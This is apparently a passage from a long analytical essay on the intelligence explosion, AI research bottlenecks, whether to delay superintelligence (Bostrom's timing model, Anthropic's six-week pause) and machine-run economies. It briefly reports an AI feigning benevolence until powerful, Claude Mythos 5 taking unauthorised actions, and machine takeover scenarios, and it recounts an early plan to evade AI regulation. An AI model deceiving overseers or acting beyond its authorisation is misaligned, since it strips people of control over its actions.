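In 1998 Yudkowsky expected the largest gains to come from an AI's ability to rewrite itself. He compared human programmers, who have no built-in sense for code, to people trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex. An AI could have a "codic cortex" and perceive what a program does as directly as people perceive shapes. Once it understood its own design, it could start the feedback loop that Good described.

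In Yudkowsky's later chain-reaction comparison, *k* here depends on how much more a smarter AI can do with the same computing power. He guessed that an AI would stall below human level until it understood its own architecture, and then quickly surpass humans.

Yudkowsky was answering Max More, who thought that human-level AI was coming but doubted that it would quickly become superintelligent. Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right, since human beings all have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at that level. But he replied that people can't redesign their own brains, so the human case doesn't tell us much about a mind that can redesign itself.

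Walsh objects that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them improve deep learning, the method that produced them. The objection is weaker against systems that write software. Business Today reports that Fable 5.2 helped rewrite a software service in another programming language, and that the new version started about 26 times faster.

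That was still a single improvement to a different program. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky likened a compiler that optimises its own code once to someone who buys one bond and spends the interest instead of reinvesting it, so the growth doesn't compound. Current models also lack the self-knowledge he imagined in 1998, because their abilities lie in billions of numerical weights that neither people nor the models can read like an ordinary program. A model therefore improves AI mainly by helping to build its successor, which takes experiments and training runs as well as thought.

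### Energy

The human brain uses about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains use, and a large model needs several such chips. The Edge essayist concedes that the first superhuman machines will need enormous amounts of electricity and will have to earn money to pay for it.

A fair comparison would measure energy per task, and the price of a task gives an upper limit. GPT-6 Astra solved the *TheoPhysEval* problems for less than $3 each on average. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $3 buys 30 kilowatt-hours, so the average problem took no more than that unless OpenAI charges less than its electricity costs. *TheoPhysEval* estimates that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and a brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour in a day. The machine's upper limit is 60 times higher, but electricity is only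 part of the price, so the true gap must be smaller. The comparison may even favour the machine once the expert's body, office and years of education are counted. Machines are clearly cheaper for this kind of work, but nobody has shown that they use less energy.

### Doublings that fit into four years

The best-known argument that these advantages will grow faster and faster comes from Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the essay on a mailing list that November and gave its interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The argument, which Hutter quotes, starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. It then supposes that AIs take over the research that makes computers faster. These AIs run on the computers they improve, so each doubling also doubles their working speed. If a doubling always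 takes two years of work as the AIs experience it, each one takes half as much calendar time as the one before.

| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Calendar time needed | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | 1.4 days | 3.996 years |

After *n* doublings the total is 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which never reaches four. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

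Yudkowsky later listed the conditions this scenario requires. The researchers must run on the chips they design. Their sensors and tools must speed up as much as their thoughts, and so must the factories that make the chips and the customers who buy them. Chips must also remain far from their physical limits. He did not consider the scenario realistic, and said it missed the interesting part of the problem because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. In the comments, Robin Hanson called the model "extremely stark" because it omits things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

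Later doublings must also not need much more work than earlier ones. Suppose each takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The calendar intervals are then 2, 2(*r*/2), 2(*r*/2)² and so on, which sum to 4/(2 − *r*) years if *r* is below 2. If *r* is 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every doubling still takes two years. If *r* is larger, progress slows.

Thorstad expects the work to get harder because research productivity tends to fall over time. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. For computer chips, he cites an eighteenfold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014.

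This last figure weakens the doubling argument less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, so each needed only about 15% more effort than the last. With *r* at 1.15, the series adds up to 4.7 years instead of four. If the past trend continued, harder ideas would delay the runaway by a few months. The difficulty might well grow faster than that as chips approach physical limits, but the more serious problem is that the calculation assumes everything research requires will speed up, including the building of factories.

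### Bottlenecks

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes 90% of research a thousand times faster, the overall speedup is S = 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to ten, because the other 10% of research would take as long as before. Thorstad, who takes the point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, expects the slow steps to include mining materials, generating energy and building plants.

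The same reasoning applies to the doubling series. If a tenth of the time in each two-year doubling can't be shortened, every doubling takes at least ten weeks, however quickly the researchers think. The series then no longer converges, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. But a doubling every ten weeks is about five a year, which would make computers 32 times faster each year. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would find this almost as hard to deal with as a true singularity.

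Yudkowsky considered one kind of bottleneck in 2008. If researchers who run a thousand times faster than people get stuck for ten years of their own time, less than four days pass in the outside world. This argument works for problems that more thought can solve, but not for a drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of research is waiting rather than thinking.

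Advocates can reply that machines will run simulations instead of waiting for real-world results. Vinge noted that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected much faster simulations to bring a comparable leap. Simulation works well where scientists already know the laws involved. For example, an agent can answer one *TheoPhysEval* problem, about disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, by solving the equations of flow, without a laboratory. Scientists don't have equally good equations for how a human body responds to a new drug.

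### Diminishing returns

Some critics think that even unlimited speed would help machines less than it seems. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that over more than 30 years, computing power and the quality of algorithms grew exponentially, but the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, each large gain in intelligence adds only a little to the rate of progress. In Felten's example, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time *T* it has grown roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

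The problem with the chess example is that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Walsh, though a sceptic himself, warns that exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Chess also lacks the feedback in dispute, since a stronger chess program doesn't help anyone write the next one.

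Walsh has a series similar to Yudkowsky's, but he halves the gains instead of the waiting times. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the previous one, the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the system never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Neither derives his assumption from data about self-improving machines.

Thorstad would say that this leaves the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. He cites a 1960 model that fitted the growth of world population and, if extended, gave an infinite population by 2026. He is right to distrust curves of this kind, but he is arguing against the prediction of a machine that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. Machines that are moderately better and much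 cheaper than people at most jobs would be enough to create a machine-dominated society.

### What people outside would see

Hutter asks whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. He first imagines a fixed amount of matter turning into better and better computers, which house a society of software minds. People outside could record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they would see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. The minds inside might notice nothing unusual if their surroundings sped up along with them.

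In Hutter's second case, the computers spread, and building them uses more and more matter. People then compete for resources with minds superior to theirs, and Hutter thinks they can probably only flee, until the expansion overtakes them. How much the machines take therefore matters most to people outside. But even the contained explosion is a problem for a peaceful transition, because people can't supervise or consent to something that looks like noise to them.

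### How the claims fare in 2026

The physics results strongly support the claim that machines are efficient at well-defined intellectual work. Assuming an expert costs $400 a day, GPT-6 Astra did the *TheoPhysEval* calculations for less than a hundredth of what an expert would cost, and almost without error. But Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. Physicists must also build theories, ask good questions of them, and turn the questions into calculations. If calculation takes up 30% of the time spent on a project, doing it instantly makes the project only 1.4 times faster.

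In October 2026, one could still write that agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A month later, according to TechRadar, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes. Agents have gone much further in mathematics, where the work can consist entirely of thinking, and have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

Their success is uneven, however. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 open conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. It also disproved a third, but went over the intended budget in doing so. The other four models resolved none. Astra's failed attempts cost about $550 each, and all 68 of its attempts together cost less than $40,000, which is cheap for two new results.

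The Remote Labor Index is a broader test that measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Sceptics who rely on bottlenecks need to account for this steep rise, because the index measures finished projects. Still, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

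Software companies provide the clearest sign of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of why releases lagged behind coding. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times faster, then coding made up about 36% of the work of releasing software, so even instantaneous coding would raise releases by no more than about 56%. The estimate is crude, since 180% is the top of the range and more activity doesn't always mean faster progress.

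The share is also likely to change, because machines are taking over some of the slow steps. Anthropic's agents tested and reviewed the code for their operating system as well as writing it. The remaining steps include those in which a person decides what to build, checks the result or refuses to approve it. These steps slow the work down, but they are also how people keep control of it. A company that wants the full benefit of fast machines has a reason to remove these steps, and so do its competitors.

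### Machines in charge of firms and governments

If machines make better decisions than people, perhaps they should run companies and eventually states. The Edge essayist accepts the first half of this argument. Society already contains powerful non-human agents with legal rights, namely corporations, which have no feelings for anyone but mostly obey the law and make useful things. Company boards like to delegate, and trading machines have already put human day-traders out of business. The essayist expects computers to take over more and more decisions until they run the world, with cheaper goods and more leisure for everyone. In this account, nobody seizes power, because boards hand it to the machines that earn them more money.

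But the essayist considers machine-run governments "much more hazardous", and mostly argues against letting machines govern, although the essay's title welcomes machine overlords. Unlike a company, which has to follow laws that others make, a government makes its own and competes through taxation, punishment and war. In one scenario, which the essayist thinks unlikely, a machine ruler tortures people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it.

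It would be hard to keep machines in companies and out of government. Companies obey the law largely because states enforce it, and officials can't easily police firms run by machines that think much faster than they do. Those officials would soon want machines of their own. People also don't agree on how to measure success in government. A machine might predict the effects of a tax better than any minister, but citizens would still disagree about how much equality matters.

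Even in business, a machine can be efficient without being any use to people. The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent machines that do exactly what competition between firms rewards. He assumes that the firms which keep the most earnings grow fastest and displace the rest. In simplified form, their retained earnings are

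RE = F − *w*L − (*i* + δ)K − *g*.

F is the value of production, *w*L is wages times labour, and *g* is tax. K is capital, on which firms pay owners a return *i* and lose δ to wear and tear. People share in what firms produce through wages, returns to owners and taxes, all of which reduce retained earnings. Competition therefore favours firms that pay people as little as possible. Workers lose first, but owners can lose too, since a firm that pays no dividends can outgrow one that does. Eventually firms might buy only from one another, and the economy would keep growing very efficiently without serving any purpose.

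Pueyo gets this result by removing almost every political restraint on markets and almost every technical limit on machines. In reality, shareholders can dismiss managers, and governments can raise taxes and spend the money on their citizens. His scenario is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows a gap in the argument from efficiency. A machine can be efficient only at reaching some goal, and competition may select goals that nobody wanted. Making each machine obey its company would not help, because the machines in Pueyo's scenario already serve their firms perfectly.

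The Edge essayist says machines will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while", but doesn't explain what happens afterwards. Pueyo's answer is to bring markets under democratic control and stop treating growth as the aim of the economy. He thinks this will work only if people do it before they become too dependent on the machines, which could happen well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

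## The argument that delay costs lives

Pueyo's remedy needs time, because people would have to bring markets under democratic control before coming to depend on the machines. The early Singularitarians thought the singularity was urgent, because people whom a superintelligence might save were dying every day, and because a deadlier invention might arrive first. How much delay this argument rules out depends on whether future people count, and on how much safer the delay would make the superintelligence.

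### A superweapon or a superintelligence

Yudkowsky wrote, under the principle of Apotheosis, that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He wanted to end all of it, including old age, poverty, torture and tyranny, though he added that this could never be a promise.

He gave his reasons for haste under Solidarity. He argued that if humanity lasts another thousand years, somebody will build an AI or improve the human brain, whatever safeguards exist, and that evolution would produce a superintelligence within a million years anyway. This is a reason to think people can't avoid the question forever, but not a reason to hurry.

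Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because something worse might come first. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence", he wrote, and people can only choose the order. He preferred the superintelligence because it can have a conscience, so it would at least not be blindly destructive. But it might not have one, and in the same document he admitted that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. Such a superintelligence would itself be a superweapon, so building it first would not help.

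He also thought delay was pointless because it would leave humanity with the same options, and that it would condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he did not want them to die. Delay does leave the options the same, but it may change the odds. A patient who waits for a better surgeon still has to choose whether to have the operation, but may be much more likely to survive it.

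In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) turned the argument into a schedule, aiming for a self-improving AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. The dates were his guess at the deadline for developing it before nanotechnology, not forecasts. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth, and thought a war with billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure.

The plan was to publish the core design of an AI as free software and promote it first as a tool that makes programming cheaper. An industry would then grow around it and do most of the development work. Yudkowsky soon added a note that much of this was obsolete, because a small private team might be able to build the AI by itself.

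The plan is nonviolent, but its urgency conflicts with getting public consent. The safest path Yudkowsky could describe was one where politicians didn't interfere and nobody outside a technophile minority heard about the singularity, or at least believed in it. He doubted this was possible. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought Singularitarians should oppose the rules and evade them if they passed. He also thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

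Both of his dates passed without a nanotechnological war. He had warned that nobody could count on having until 2020, so he seems to have overestimated at least this danger of waiting.

### One project instead of many

The same reasoning applies to how people should spend their time and money. If one machine could cure diseases, end poverty and prevent wars, an hour spent building it might do more good than an hour spent on any of these problems separately. Yudkowsky felt this way, and wrote that he could look any starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye because he was working to stop all such suffering.

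However large the benefits of a singularity, an hour's work toward it does good only if it changes when or whether the singularity arrives. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 104 people die each minute. Suppose a medical charity can save a life for $5,000, or 104 lives for $520,000. Giving that sum to an AI project would do more good only if it brought the singularity forward by more than a minute. If the world already spends $500 billion a year on AI, the gift adds about a millionth to a year's spending. Even if progress rises in proportion to spending, the gift would bring the singularity forward by about half a minute.

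In 2000, one more person might have mattered far more because few people were working towards a singularity, but they might also have made no difference, since nobody knew which work would prove useful. If haste makes the machine more dangerous, a donation that speeds up its development can do harm on the same enormous scale as the hoped-for benefit.

The Singularity Institute came to take this last possibility seriously. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) still hoped that AI would eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks. But they warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop, and that an AI might become superintelligent faster than researchers could develop safety measures. They still thought work on AI could do an unusual amount of good, but now they meant work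 on safety. They wanted people to focus on efforts whose benefits would compound over time, such as designing AI with stable goals, modeling the risks, and building international cooperation to avoid an arms race.

### Lives lost per second

Nick Bostrom had already given the best argument for this change in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper opens with a much bolder case for speed than Yudkowsky's. It argues that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support happy lives, and that this energy is wasted until such a civilisation exists.

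Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

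"Astronomical Waste", by Nick Bostrom, includes a lower estimate for readers who doubt that software can have experiences. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay in colonizing it would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. By comparison, Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day is fewer than two per second.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should minimise existential risk, by which he means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The losses from delay seem to favour doing everything to speed up technology instead, but extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only the beginning. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses a hundredth of the total, as much as one percentage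 point of extinction risk loses in expectation. Bostrom puts the equivalent delay at "over 10 million" years because galaxies last for billions of years.

The argument depends little on the astronomical numbers. If the supercluster could hold only a millionth as many people, the losses from delay and from extinction would both be a millionth as large, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The argument rests on the assumptions that the future could be very long and that a good life in the far future counts as much as one today.

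Many people reject the second assumption. They think it is bad when someone dies, but not when a possible person never comes into existence. Bostrom calls this kind of view person-affecting and agrees that it gives speed much more weight. Living people who might survive into an age of enormously long lives have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's argument about his grandparents works best on a person-affecting view.

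### How much safety a year must buy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.75% of the world's population of about 8.3 billion.

Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end death, that a failed one would kill everyone, and that only people alive today count. Let *p* be the chance of failure if developers launch now and *p*′ the chance if they wait a year. Launching now gives the average person a 1 − *p* chance of survival. Waiting gives 0.9925 × (1 − *p*′), because 0.75% of people die during the year. Waiting is better if

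*p* − *p*′ > 0.0075 × (1 − *p*′).

When the risk is small, a year's delay has to reduce it by about 0.75 percentage points. A somewhat smaller reduction is enough when the risk is large, because the people who die while waiting might have died in the launch anyway. For example, a risk of 20% only needs to fall to about 19.4%.

If success would only lengthen lives, an even smaller reduction in risk would justify delay. Suppose success adds 20 years to an average of 40 remaining. People who die during the delay miss the extra 20 years, while people who die in a failed launch lose all 60. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of failure by roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

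Counting future people lowers the threshold much more. A year's delay still results in the deaths of 0.75% of living people, but extinction also prevents all future people from existing. If there would be *F* future people for each living one, the threshold is about 0.75/(1 + *F*) percentage points.

| Who counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Living people only | 0.75 percentage points |
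| Also 9 future people for each living person | 0.075 percentage points |
| Also 99 future people for each living person | 0.0075 percentage points |
| Bostrom's supercluster, usable for a billion years | 0.0000001 percentage points |

The second row has nine future people for each living one, or about 75 billion future people. At about 130 million births a year, they would all be born within six centuries, so the figure doesn't depend on space colonies.

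Yudkowsky's argument about a superweapon changes the calculation in a different way. If there is a 5% chance each year that some other invention destroys humanity, and a superintelligence would remove that danger, then a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by up to about 5.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Counting future people lowers this only to about 5 points, because the other invention would also prevent those people from existing. Somebody who cares about the far future can therefore dismiss the argument from 150,000 deaths a day, but not the argument from the superweapon. Yudkowsky expected a war that might destroy humanity within about ten years, so hurrying was reasonable given his beliefs, and any mistake he made was in the forecast.

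### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 2026 paper develops the case as it applies to people alive today in much more detail. He thinks building a superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, as some writers describe it, and more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky now argues, with Nate Soares, that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

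His first model compares launching now with never launching. People have on average about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This figure is less useful than it looks. Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying today in return for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, and Bostrom himself notes that most people would refuse even a coin toss between death and twice as long to live. Nor is "never" the only alternative to "now". His next model therefore asks how long to wait if safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The web edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these answers, among others:

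| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting longer brings little benefit.

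These results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, *m*₀, until the launch. For a life expectancy of 40 years, *m*₀ has to be 1/40, or 2.5%. But only 0.75% of people die each year, because most people die old and much of the world's population is young. The model therefore makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they are.

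The effect is large. If *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, a 10% yearly cut in risk and 1/1,400 for *m*₁, *P* is 18.6%. A risk of 20% falls to this level in about eight months, as in the table. With a death rate of 0.75%, *P* is only 6%, and the best wait is more than 11 years. People now alive would die somewhat faster as they aged, which shortens the best wait to roughly ten years. So even someone who cares only about the living could reasonably want a long delay.

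The waits in the model also get longer if people care less about benefits the further off they are, because centuries of extra life then lose much of their value. They get shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people have less to lose by waiting. Everyone would have less to lose if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom's example is a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer machine would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, although much of the case for speed depends on it.

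Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tests, the best course for people now alive is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing about a future one. But a company that has just won a race may be reluctant to stop, and the pause has to happen when rivals are closest to catching up. He also warns that a pause can backfire if it starts too early, if it moves the work into secret or military projects, or if faster computers accumulate in the meantime and make the next advance more sudden.

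Bostrom's 2026 paper does not withdraw his 2003 conclusion. It leaves out future generations, and he says it does not by itself support any particular policy. One edition calls it "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the other calls it only "plausible", which suits the evidence better.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In late 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, chose to delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feels the harm of waiting as keenly as Yudkowsky did. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He nevertheless argues that companies must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up.

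*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on what developers and governments do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage that made the news. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

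Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

Outsiders can't easily check the November delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that only Anthropic knows the original date and that the company had already told investors about the delay in October. But the author accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

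Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company still makes most of the progress it would have made without the delay.

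Suppose the delay postpones a cure for death by the same two to three days. At 170,000 deaths a day, between 340,000 and 510,000 more people would die. That is a terrible loss, but it is about 0.005% of the people alive. For the population as a whole, the delay would be worth it if six weeks of work on security and alignment reduced the chance of everyone being killed by about one in 20,000. That seems a modest requirement, though nobody can measure so small a change.

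Anthropic's other commitment, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, since researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

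Yudkowsky's old worry about who would build the technology instead is now mostly about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so the lead may shrink more slowly than people fear. A delay of a few months may therefore be safe even without an agreement, but a delay of many years probably wouldn't be.

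Lifland and his colleagues want to wait many years, with an international deal to make that possible. A ten-year wait would mean the deaths of seven or eight in every hundred people now alive, if success would otherwise have saved them. Someone who counts only people now alive, and who puts the risk of launching now at 5%, can't justify the wait, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer people than would die in the meantime. If they instead put the risk at 50% and thought ten years of work could halve it, they could easily justify waiting.

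## Peaceful change through trade and property law

Hans Moravec and Robin Hanson expected the singularity to resemble ordinary economic history more than the single launch described in the arguments about delay, which either saves people or kills them. In their account, machines take over the work, people retire on the proceeds, and the machines leave people's property alone because they depend on the same laws. This does not require anyone to design a perfectly benevolent machine, but property law would have to keep protecting people after they had nothing left to sell.

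### From wages to capital

The process starts with a fall in wages. Employers won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, so if a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, no bookkeeper can charge much more than $2 an hour. Jobs needn't vanish at once. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that people could keep working alongside machines if there were only a few machines, or if the two were good at very different things. But once factories can make more machines than anyone needs, people may lose their work to machines, as horses lost almost all transport work to cars.

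People would then live on capital or transfers. A shareholder in a fully automated company would still collect dividends, but someone with only their labour to sell would need a pension from the state.

### Moravec's pensioners

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to reason like humans between 2030 and 2040. He first considered a future in which people earn their living by amusing one another while robots run farming and manufacturing. Service workers today get much of their money from people who work in farms and factories, and they spend it on what those industries make. Robots don't buy entertainment, so once they replace those workers, money flows into the automated industries and stops coming back. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

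Dividends would return some of the money, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would put up with serving a small class of hereditary owners. James Albus, who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec thought the American social security system could serve the same purpose. The government would tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age until everyone received a pension from birth.

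A pension of $20,000 a year for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost $166 trillion a year, more than the roughly $120 trillion the world now produces annually. If automation made output ten times larger, a tax of about 14% of output would pay for it. The scheme is therefore affordable late in automation but not early, when the first people lose their jobs.

Moravec relied on control at least as much as on trade. Robot companies could own property and make contracts, as companies do now, but only humans could vote. Legislators would have all of corporate law, including human rights and anti-trust rules, written into the companies' software so that the companies would not want to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, "police" clauses would oblige the others to cut off its supplies or use force against it.

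This plan involves coercion beyond the taxes. Moravec described the robots' position as "disenfranchised bondage", although he would have engineers build them to enjoy it. Anyone who chose to become a robot would have great power without the companies' built-in laws, so he would require them to give up their vote and pension, accept a severance payment and leave Earth.

He openly acknowledged that the pensioners would have little influence. Companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and steer people with small nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". In his later book *Robot*, according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), people own the robot corporations only in name and may end up like animals in a nature reserve, or pets. People could have little say in such a future even if it were entirely non-violent.

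### Hanson's preference for law

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they wanted. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, two dozen experts were happy to have powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argues that both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

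Hanson compares choosing what robots should be like to choosing a country to emigrate to. Someone who had to leave their country would want one with cheap goods, demand for their skills and little crime. They wouldn't choose it because its people were short and sickly, or because of its answers to a survey of values. Similarly, he argues, while robots are about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, because both sides can then gain from trade. Once robots are far more capable, people will have few skills to offer and will be more like retirees abroad, who mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson expects robots to respect people's property if the law that protects it also keeps the peace among robots.

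One reader objected that if engineers can make robots obey the law, they can presumably give them other values too. But Hanson's argument doesn't depend on robots valuing the law, since even a selfish robot will obey if it expects punishment. The argument is weaker on enforcement. A retiree abroad can call the police, who are at least as strong as the local burglars. In Hanson's later era, only other robots could stop a robot, so people would need a reason to think those robots would do so.

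### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes this future in detail for uploads, which he calls ems. Businesses copy the ems of a thousand or so very productive people until there are billions of ems, and competition pushes wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware. Biological humans can't earn wages, but they start out owning most of the property from which the new economy grows. Their total wealth therefore rises fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls.

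According to the book's *Introduction*, the em economy might double roughly every month, and the era might last only a year or two. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* notes that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so growth would be 180 times faster. Two years of monthly doublings would make the economy about 17 million times larger.

Hanson bases this estimate partly on how long today's factories would take to make their own mass in new equipment. Normally, a shortage of workers limits what extra equipment can do. In the common textbook formula Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. But if factories can make workers as quickly as they make equipment, capital and labour can double together, which doubles output. Hanson also draws on history. Growth sped up enormously when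 people moved from foraging to farming, and again from farming to industry, so he expects the next transition to bring another jump.

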